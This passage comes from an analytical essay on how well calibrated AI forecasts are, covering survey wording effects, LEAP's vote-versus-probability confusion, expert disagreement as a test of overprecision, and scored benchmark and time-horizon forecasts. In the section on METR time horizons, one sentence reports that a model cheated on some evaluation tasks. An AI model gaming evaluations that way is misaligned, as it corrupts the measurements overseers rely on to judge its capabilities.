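| 4 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 20 years | 24 years | 28 years |
| 60 years | 61 years | 63 years |

The correction matters much more for narrow intervals than for wide ones. A 15-year shift makes little difference to a 60-year interval, which already allows for a lot of uncertainty, but even a small dependence on wording would make a four-year interval too narrow.

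This calculation applies to a forecast obtained with a single wording. The averaged curves in the author survey already combine both forms of the question, so widening them again would count the same error twice. The calculation might also overstate the error in forecasts by people who have studied AI timelines for years. Kokotajlo and Ord publish whole distributions, and a questionnaire's format probably influences their dates less than those of a busy conference author.

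### Votes reported as probabilities

Wording can also confuse the people who write the questions. LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

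However, the panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. They had not predicted how probable each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

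We can adapt an example from *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. Suppose a panelist thinks that 90% of her colleagues will vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will if it is not. If she sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, she should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of them to vote "rapid". If she instead answered that 23% of them would vote "rapid", she would see only about a 4% chance of rapid progress.

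An expert's answer can also be lower than her own probability. If she expected 60% of her colleagues to recognize rapid progress when it happened and 5% to see it when it didn't, an answer of 23% would imply that she thought rapid progress had a probability of about 33%. So we cannot recover the experts' beliefs from the published figure without knowing how well they expected their colleagues to judge whether progress was rapid.

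By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now describes the 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". That is an accurate description of the question, but some panelists may have understood it differently. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question. The published average probably combines predicted votes with ordinary probabilities.

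The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, also replied that the error had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepts both points and notes that this was only one of 18 questions, but suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a question about votes for scoring. LEAP's AGI question from spring 2026 is clearer because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for an actual probability, although the probability was still about the panel's future opinion.

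Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, and the description might have pulled their expectations upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The institute would need to give a random part of the panel different scenarios to find out whether the original ones influenced the answers.

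### Noise or overprecision?

If a forecaster's date depends on the wording of the question, her central date is unreliable. Her range may still be wide enough, because she may have allowed for that unreliability. To find out, we need to compare the size of the wording effect with the width of the ranges that people gave.

Respondents asked to name years typically gave an 80% interval of 2028 to 2073 for HLMI. Those asked for probabilities put the 50% point at about 2063, which is inside that interval. The dates were therefore noisy and biased by the form of the question, but the ranges were wide enough to cover the shift.

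The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to reconcile with the stated intervals. The typical 80% interval for FAOL, built from the median answers in the same way, runs from 2063 to 2123. It overlaps with the typical interval for HLMI only from 2063 to 2073. If the two questions are about the same event, and it happens in any other year, at least one of the intervals will not contain it. Their average hit rate would then be at most 50%, although both groups claimed 80%. That would be overprecision, and we could detect it without waiting for the outcome.

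The argument assumes that the two milestones are the same event, but respondents may not have believed that. In the exchange with Bouchard, the LEAP author said that people can reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks means automating all occupations. If many respondents thought that FAOL required machines to have taken over every job, both intervals could be right. The intervals come from median answers, and some individuals gave much wider ranges.

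Adamczewski suggests that if small changes in a question can move the answers this far, it may be better to call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable" than to say that experts disagree. A range can be overprecise only if it expresses a belief, and some respondents may have formed their beliefs only while answering. The survey is stronger evidence that AI researchers' central dates are unreliable than that their ranges are too narrow. But anyone who takes a central date from the survey and puts a range of only a few years around it will be overprecise, even if the researchers were not.

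## Does disagreement between experts show that individual experts are overconfident?

As with the dates for HLMI and FAOL, disagreement between people can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answer. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited visitors to his website to answer about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. People gave a probability for half of the questions and, for the other half, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

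One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would have beaten in a major programming contest. Respondents gave ranges that they claimed to be 90% sure contained the answer, and any of them could have made certain of this by answering 0 to 100%. Carlini (2025) pointed out that at most half of the ranges will contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

The same reasoning works for any set of ranges about one quantity. The group's best possible hit rate is the largest share of ranges that contain the same value. For example, five people might give these 90% ranges for the year of some event: 2027–2030, 2028–2033, 2029–2035, 2034–2045 and 2040–2060. The years 2029 and 2030 each lie in three of the ranges, and no year lies in more, so the hit rate cannot exceed 60%. If the event happens in 2050, it will be only 20%.

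On one of Carlini's questions, most people were very confident either that something would happen or that it would not. If half of a group says 95% and the other half says 5%, half the group will be badly wrong whatever happens.

But a single question is weak evidence. If Carlini asked for 15 ranges and the hit rate on one question was 50%, his readers could still reach 90% overall by averaging 93% on the other 14. Carlini thinks the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions, but he gives a figure only for this one. The other evidence he mentions is less formal. For example, some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

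Carlini's readers were not a panel of experts either. Some thought the best AI system would beat fewer than half of the contestants, although he believes OpenAI's o1 model could probably already have done better than that in some contests. These readers were probably already wrong when they answered because they had not kept up with the field.

### How far calibrated experts can disagree

Comparing variances uses more of the information in the forecasts than calculating the best possible hit rate, which depends only on where the ranges overlap. Suppose two experts' distributions for AGI's arrival year have means of 2032 and 2044, each with a standard deviation of five years. Each distribution has a variance of 25, and the variance between their means is 36.

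| AGI arrives in | Experts' errors (years) | Average squared error | Squared error of the group mean, 2038 | Variance between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2038 | 6 and 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 2032 | 0 and 12 | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| 2050 | 18 and 6 | 180 | 144 | 36 |

In every row, the average squared error is the sum of the last two columns. To see why, let *y* be the outcome, *m* an expert's mean and *M* the mean of the whole group. An expert's error, *m* − *y*, is (*M* − *y*) + (*m* − *M*). Squaring this gives (*M* − *y*)² + (*m* − *M*)² + 2(*M* − *y*)(*m* − *M*). When we average over the experts, the last term disappears because their deviations from the group mean add up to zero. This leaves the squared error of the group mean plus the variance between experts. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994).

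The average squared error is therefore never smaller than the variance between experts. In the example it is at least 36, but both experts stated a variance of 25, so their squared errors will be larger on average than their forecasts implied, whatever the arrival date.

If experts are calibrated, their stated variances match their squared errors on average over many questions. Their average stated variance must then be at least as large as the variance between their estimates. The pooled variance is the sum of the two, so the experts' own stated variance must make up at least half of it. It makes up exactly half only if the mean of their estimates is right every time.

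Calibrated experts can still disagree a lot. *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2021) gives an example, which we simplify here. Suppose a quantity is the sum of three independent parts, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. One forecaster sees only the first part, another sees only the second, and nobody sees the third. Each uses the value of the part she sees as her forecast, and correctly states a variance of 2 for the other two parts combined. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet their forecasts differ, and the variance between them averages 0.5. The variance within each forecast is 2, which is 80% of the average total of 2.5.

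If the parts follow bell curves, the variance between these two forecasters will exceed 2 on about 5% of questions by chance. So we can't conclude from one large disagreement that two experts are overconfident; we need an average over many questions.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP asks experts for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates of quantities such as the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2030. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's three answers, averaged the curves and calculated how much of the variance in the combined curve came from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. Over the first three waves, uncertainty within experts made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between them made up 51%.

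This is slightly below the 50% minimum for calibrated experts. If the average forecast is exactly right on every question, the experts' stated uncertainty will be about right. But any error in the average forecast adds to the experts' own errors, and the average is unlikely to be exactly right about AI in 2030 or 2040. The table shows how much wider the experts' distributions would need to be for different errors in the average forecast.

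| Typical miss of the group mean, relative to the spread of experts' means | Share of variance within experts, if calibrated | Required increase in LEAP experts' standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% |
| Half as large | 56% | 14% |
| Equally large | 67% | 44% |
| Twice as large | 83% | 128% |

For example, the experts forecast the percentage of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of its variance was within experts. The typical stated standard deviation was therefore about 16 points, and the standard deviation between experts' means was about 15. The experts' stated uncertainty is large enough only if the group mean falls within about 5 points of the truth. That would be a very good forecast, given that a quarter of the experts had medians of 9% or less and another quarter had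 medians of 30% or more.

Disagreement on this question also grew faster than stated uncertainty as the experts looked further ahead. Between the forecasts for 2025 and 2030, the typical stated standard deviation rose about 3.5-fold, while the spread between experts rose about 4.5-fold. The reverse was true for the share of drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, where experts' own stated uncertainty accounted for 41% of the variance in the 2030 forecasts and 48% in the 2040 forecasts.

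The public did worse than the experts, with only 37% of the variance in the public's forecasts within individuals. Even if the public's average forecasts were all exactly right, individuals' standard deviations would need to be about 30% larger to be calibrated.

### Could the experts still be calibrated?

The 49% depends on how Murphy and colleagues combined the answers. Some questions are in dollars and others are in percentages, so adding their variances makes no sense. Averaging each question's share avoids this, and the 50% minimum still applies to the average if experts are calibrated relative to each question's pooled spread. But someone who expects rapid progress in one area probably expects it in others, so the average provides less evidence than it would if the questions were independent.

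Variance is also sensitive to extreme values, which the experts did not state. Murphy and colleagues used a beta distribution for quantities with both an upper and a lower limit and a gamma distribution for those with only one. Half of each expert's probability lies outside the quartiles, where its spread depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable there. If the experts believed in longer tails than these curves have, they were more uncertain than the calculation shows.

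We can do a rough check without the tails. For work hours, the middle half of experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, a range of 21 points. The median 25th and 75th percentiles that experts gave were 9% and 28%, a range of 19 points. If both spreads follow bell curves, experts' own uncertainty accounts for 19² ÷ (19² + 21²), or 45% of the variance, less than the 53% from the fitted curves. The same calculation gives 45% for self-driving trips in 2030 and about 40% for AI-discovered drugs in 2040, also lower than the fitted figures. The median percentiles come from separate answers and do not describe any one expert's range, but the tails of the fitted curves do not seem to have created the result.

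More seriously, experts may have understood the questions differently. If two people are forecasting different quantities, both can be right, and the minimum does not apply. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. They kept the one about AI-discovered drugs, which requires forecasters to judge whether a drug would likely have been developed without post-2022 AI capabilities. The low share within experts on that question might reflect different views about which drugs count.

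Suppose different readings of the questions caused half of the disagreement in LEAP. The remaining variance between experts would be about 25% of the original total, compared with 49% for uncertainty within experts. The group mean could then miss by almost as much as the remaining spread between experts, and the experts would still not be overconfident. However, the question about the percentage of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars is hard to misread, and uncertainty within experts still made up only 53% of its variance. On that question, experts would be overconfident if the group mean missed by more than about a third of the spread between them.

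A clear failure of the test shows only that the group's average stated uncertainty was too small, not which experts were overconfident. Suppose nine experts out of ten expect a value of 10% and the tenth expects 60%, all with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance between their estimates is 225, more than twice the variance of 100 that each expert stated. But if the true value is 10%, the first nine were exactly right and their ranges were, if anything, too wide. Only the tenth was overconfident, missing by five standard deviations.

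I think LEAP's experts are probably overprecise on average, because their forecasts leave so little room for a shared error. How overprecise they are is much less certain, since that depends on outcomes nobody has seen yet.

### What the experts disagree about

A variance decomposition can also help find the source of a disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists. They wanted to test Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will progress. The economists forecast variables such as GDP growth and the share of adults in the labour force, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave the probability of each scenario.

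Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth if AI progress is slow and 4% if it is rapid. One sees a 10% chance of rapid progress and the other sees a 90% chance, so their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.8%, and the difference comes entirely from their disagreement about AI. If they instead both saw a 50% chance of rapid progress, but one expected 2% growth in either case and the other expected 4%, they would disagree only about the economy.

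For GDP growth in 2030, the economists were much more like the second pair. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16% of the total variance, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities made up 0.3%. The remaining 84% was individual economists' uncertainty. Results for the other variables were similar, although disagreement made up a larger share of the variance in longer-range forecasts. For labour force participation, its share was about 12% for 2030 and 40% for 2050.

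Economists still disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their GDP forecasts because they don't expect AI to change growth much by 2030. The median growth forecast was 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid progress. An economist who raised her probability of rapid progress from 7% to 20% would therefore add only about 0.1 percentage points to her forecast.

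Some of the disagreement about economics could also be hidden disagreement about AI. Each scenario combined progress in research, coding, robotics and other areas, so two economists could picture different technologies when they read "rapid". Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because the economists' written explanations showed fairly consistent interpretations. They also left out 11 to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because the overall forecasts were inconsistent with the forecasts for the scenarios.

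A similar exercise would be useful for AGI dates. A panel could ask each expert for a date under several assumptions, such as that AI can, or can't, automate most AI research by 2028. If the experts gave similar dates when they all made the same assumption, they would know which question to argue about.

### Agreement does not prove calibration

The economists' GDP forecasts easily pass the variance test, because 84% of the variance is within individuals. But a group can also pass if its members all make the same mistake. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have relied on them too heavily. That would bring the forecasts closer together without making any of them more accurate.

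Old information can have the same effect. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a model in which forecasters learn about a changing quantity at different times. As their information gets older, each forecaster should become less certain, but they disagree less because their forecasts all move towards the long-run average. If AI experts all based their forecasts on last year's models, they might agree closely and still be badly wrong.

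Studies of economic surveys also show that disagreement is an unreliable guide to uncertainty. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) finds that when inflation is at its target, about nine-tenths of the variance in a survey of forecasters comes from individuals' own uncertainty. In the European Central Bank's survey, Rich and Tracy, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Dallas, found almost no relationship between how much forecasters disagreed and how uncertain they said they were.

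*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* divides the total uncertainty in a group's forecasts into the disagreement among the forecasters and the expected effect of future shocks that would surprise all of them. Disagreement is therefore a worse guide to total uncertainty when conditions are unstable or the forecast looks far ahead, and both are true of AGI forecasts. A new technique, a war or a ban on large training runs could make every expert's date wrong in the same direction. A calibrated expert needs to allow for such events as well as for the chance that her colleagues are right.

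### Should disagreement make an expert less confident?

Toby Ord thinks each forecaster should respond to disagreement by widening her own distribution. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that anyone with a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that her epistemic peers, people as well informed and capable as she is, see things more clearly than she does. Yet a peer will see things more clearly half the time. Ord adds that the people who disagree about AI come from different fields, and no individual is well placed to judge all of their evidence and methods.

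The philosophers David Christensen and Adam Elga defended a general form of this argument in 2007. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither should remain confident in her own answer, because she has no independent reason to think her friend made the mistake. Elga argues that we should give a peer's opinion the same weight as our own.

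The two experts in the table have means of 2032 and 2044, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the first expert thinks the second is equally likely to be right, she should average the two distributions. Her mean then moves to 2038 and her variance becomes 25 + 36 = 61, so her standard deviation rises from five to 7.8 years.

One reply is that experts who disagree aren't peers, because some have better evidence. For example, employees of AI companies can see models that nobody else has used. LEAP is only a limited test of this. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs, and found significant differences in 7.8% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The experts' field therefore does not seem to explain their disagreement. But only 8% of respondents to the first wave worked at a leading AI company,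 so their private knowledge could not have affected the results much.

When experts have different evidence, it is better for them to share it than to average their forecasts. In the example adapted from Knüppel and Krüger, each forecaster saw one of three parts and stated a variance of 2. If they averaged their means, the expected squared error would fall to 1.5. If they told each other what they had seen, it would fall to 1, and both could justifiably give narrower ranges. Disagreement is a reason to widen a range only if it remains after the experts have compared their evidence, or if they cannot compare it. Ord's argument is about lasting disagreement, which fits the debate over AGI, where Kokotajlo and Erdil have heard each other's main arguments and still disagree.

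Some experts are surely more competent than others, and Carlini's readers who had not followed recent progress should count for less than those who had. An expert could therefore reply that her estimate deserves more weight than her rival's, but she needs independent evidence for this, such as a better forecasting record. The fact that her rival expects a different date is not evidence that she is the better judge. Even if she has a strong claim to better judgement, she should not ignore the rival. If the expert who expects AGI in 2032 gives the other distribution a weight of only 10%, her mean moves by about a year, but her standard deviation still rises from 5 to 6.2 years. To keep a narrow range, she would have to be almost certain that the other expert is wrong.

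The remaining problem is that the same information can count twice. If ten experts expect AGI soon because they have all read the same analysis of recent trends, treating their forecasts as ten separate pieces of evidence would give that analysis too much weight. Disagreement can also count twice. An expert may already have widened her range because respected colleagues disagree with her, and averaging her distribution with theirs would then widen it again. Even without this double counting, pooled forecasts can be too wide if the individual forecasters are calibrated.

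An expert can partly check whether her range already accounts for her peers' views by seeing whether it contains their central dates. In March 2026, Kokotajlo gave an 80% interval of 2027 to after 2050. It included Ord's median of 2038 and the 2045 median that Erdil then gave for the full automation of remote work, although their milestones were not identical to his. Ord's argument gives Kokotajlo little reason to widen that interval. It applies much more strongly to Amodei's statement that a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030, which implies a very low probability of arrival as late as either median.

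## How often have short-range AI forecasts contained what happened?

Disagreement between forecasters puts a lower limit on their errors, but we need outcomes to measure how large the errors are. We don't have outcomes yet for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but we do for many forecasts of AI progress one or two years ahead. Some of those forecasters gave ranges as well as central estimates.

### The MATH benchmark

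In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, which are sets of problems researchers use to score AI systems. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. They gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check the widths of the forecasts as well as the central estimates.

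Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MATH, a set of math contest problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the score was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The other two results were less surprising. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on one that tests whether systems can recognize images altered to fool them.

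The forecasters were biased, since three of their four central estimates were too low. They were also too confident about MATH and MMLU, because they gave very little probability to scores as high as the actual ones.

Google published the 50.3% MATH result on the day of the deadline, so the forecast would have looked much better if the contest had closed a day earlier. Hypermind's website also limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was about a 40% chance that this limit had pushed the MMLU result outside his 90% range. But he thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a separate forecast with no limit on width. The 50.3% score, reached in 2022, was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for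 2026.

Some forecasters learned from the earlier misses. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked forecasts he had published in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters gave a narrow range for MATH that contained the result, but they missed on MMLU by a wide margin for the second year running, even though Steinhardt had publicly warned that their MMLU estimate looked too low.

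### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results.

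| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the probabilities that AI would do at least as well as it did, three of the four results were above the superforecasters' 90th percentile, and so outside their 80% interval. Only the Olympiad result was outside the experts' interval.

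Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, but they were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

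Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. However, many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such algorithms.

In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, according to Steinhardt's second report. Many of them had apparently not heard of Google's new result, or had run out of time to use it. A system reached 69.6% by June 2023.

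### Correlated errors

The superforecasters underestimated all four results, which looks like overwhelming evidence against them. If the questions were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, all four results would occur together about once in 32,000 tries (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023). With the experts' probabilities, the figure is about one in 500.

But the questions were not independent. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of it with extra training set the record on MATH. A forecaster who did not expect such a capable model would have guessed too low on both questions.

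In the extreme case, the least likely result, the Olympiad medal, happens only in worlds where the other three happen too. The probability of all four is then the probability of the medal, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The correct figures lie between these and the ones that assume independence. The superforecasters' record is poor even in the extreme case, because their forecasts imply only a one in 43 chance of all four results. The experts' record could be bad luck, because one in 12 is not very surprising.

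Correlation between questions also makes it hard to tell bias from overprecision. If AI progresses unusually fast for a period, even a forecaster with perfectly calibrated ranges may miss on many questions at once, all in the same direction. Readers need results from several different periods to tell whether she is biased.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey that AI Digest ran at the turn of 2025 is better evidence about the width of forecast ranges. Respondents gave a central estimate for each of seven quantities at the end of 2025 and could add an 80% range. Epoch AI reports what share of the valid ranges contained the result. The counts in the last column are calculated from those percentages.

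| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is human level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 129 of 149 (87%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 127 of 146 (87%) |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 91 of 130 (70%) |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 109 of 127 (86%) |
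| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 101 of 132 (77%) |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 64 of 111 (58%) |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 81 of 111 (73%) |
| All questions | | | 702 of 906 (77%) |

The total is very close to 80%. In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, experts and novices gave ranges they said they were 90% sure of, but in both groups fewer than half of the ranges contained the correct answer.

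Several things could have helped AI Digest's respondents. They were shown the current value of each quantity and only had to forecast one year ahead. A percentage has fixed limits, so a range from 40 to 90% covers half of all possible answers. The ranges were also optional. Only 35 to 39% of those who answered a question gave a valid one, and they may have been better calibrated than the rest.

The 77% is less precise than a sample of 906 ranges would suggest, because the ranges covered only seven questions and everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result. Based on how much the hit rate varied between questions, the long-run rate for forecasters like these could be anywhere from about 67% to 87%. This assumes the seven questions are independent. If the correlation between them were 0.3, they would carry only as much information as 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.3), or 2.5, independent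 questions. So these forecasters may have been moderately overprecise or not overprecise at all, but overprecision as severe as in the laboratory studies seems unlikely.

An accurate median did not mean that individual forecasters' ranges were wide enough. The median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, yet nearly a quarter of the ranges missed the result. The median for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, but only 13% of the ranges missed. The FrontierMath median was also partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and these errors largely offset each other in the combined median.

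The main fault in the revenue forecasts was a bias toward low numbers. The median was about half the true figure, so most of the ranges that missed must have ended too low. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, since the three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Even from that higher base, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected would have brought revenue to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold.

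The errors went in both directions. Respondents expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and far too much public concern. The staff of the AI Futures Project, who expect AGI early, did well overall, but some of their worst errors were overestimates of progress. Jonas Vollmer came tenth out of 413, and his worst forecast was on SWE-bench Verified, while Kokotajlo's was on RE-Bench. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmarks as people who expected it later.

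Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models would rise during the year. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could resolve. The average Brier score of the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

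This is a weak result, but it doesn't suggest overconfidence, since none of the three probabilities was close to 0 or 1. If those probabilities were right and the questions were independent, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time. Respondents were probably too sceptical that AI could help non-experts make biological weapons. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had made the same mistake in another study.

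### Time horizons

Most benchmarks stop being useful once AI systems score close to 100%, so forecasters increasingly predict an AI's time horizon, which has no upper limit. The time horizon is the length of task that the AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI the same tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's success to the human time. In a simple version, the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight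 hours and *b* is 1, the AI succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was already above the public's median forecast and covered most of the increase that the median expert and superforecaster predicted by the end of the year.

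The experts seem to have relied on an old trend. Their forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every 216 days. Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025. At the faster rate, the 80% horizon would reach about 5.6 hours by the end of 2026. The panel's central estimates were therefore probably too low, but the published medians don't show whether individual panelists gave ranges wide enough to allow for faster growth.

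On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already looked much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon when she made it, at about five hours, and METR had since estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She now guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

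The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week here means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, it falls at the very top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. Her original median was too low, but her range may have been wide enough, and her March correction may have gone too far.

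### What the horizon measures

Whether Cotra's range contained the answer also depends on how well METR can measure it. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the measurement error is lognormal, the upper end of the corresponding 60% interval is about three times the lower end. Cotra's 60% range was 15 to 40 hours, so its upper end was 2.7 times its lower end. Measurement error that large could account for the full width of her range, even without any uncertainty about AI progress.

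METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. Only five of those 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The first figure is below Cotra's range and the other two are above it.

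The November update includes much longer tasks, but the human completion times for them are mostly estimates. METR had already changed its tasks in January, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models, most of them within the old confidence intervals. Still, a forecaster predicting a horizon a year ahead is partly predicting how METR will measure it.

Reanalyses of the data suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier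 for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend should therefore allow for uneven progress.

The measure is also a poor guide to less tidy work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Faisal gives the companies' figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, so the extrapolations are roughly nine and six hours. LEAP's median of 3.4 hours is too low when judged against those extrapolations, but far too high as a forecast of what AI can reliably do in the companies' daily research.

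### Which misses people notice

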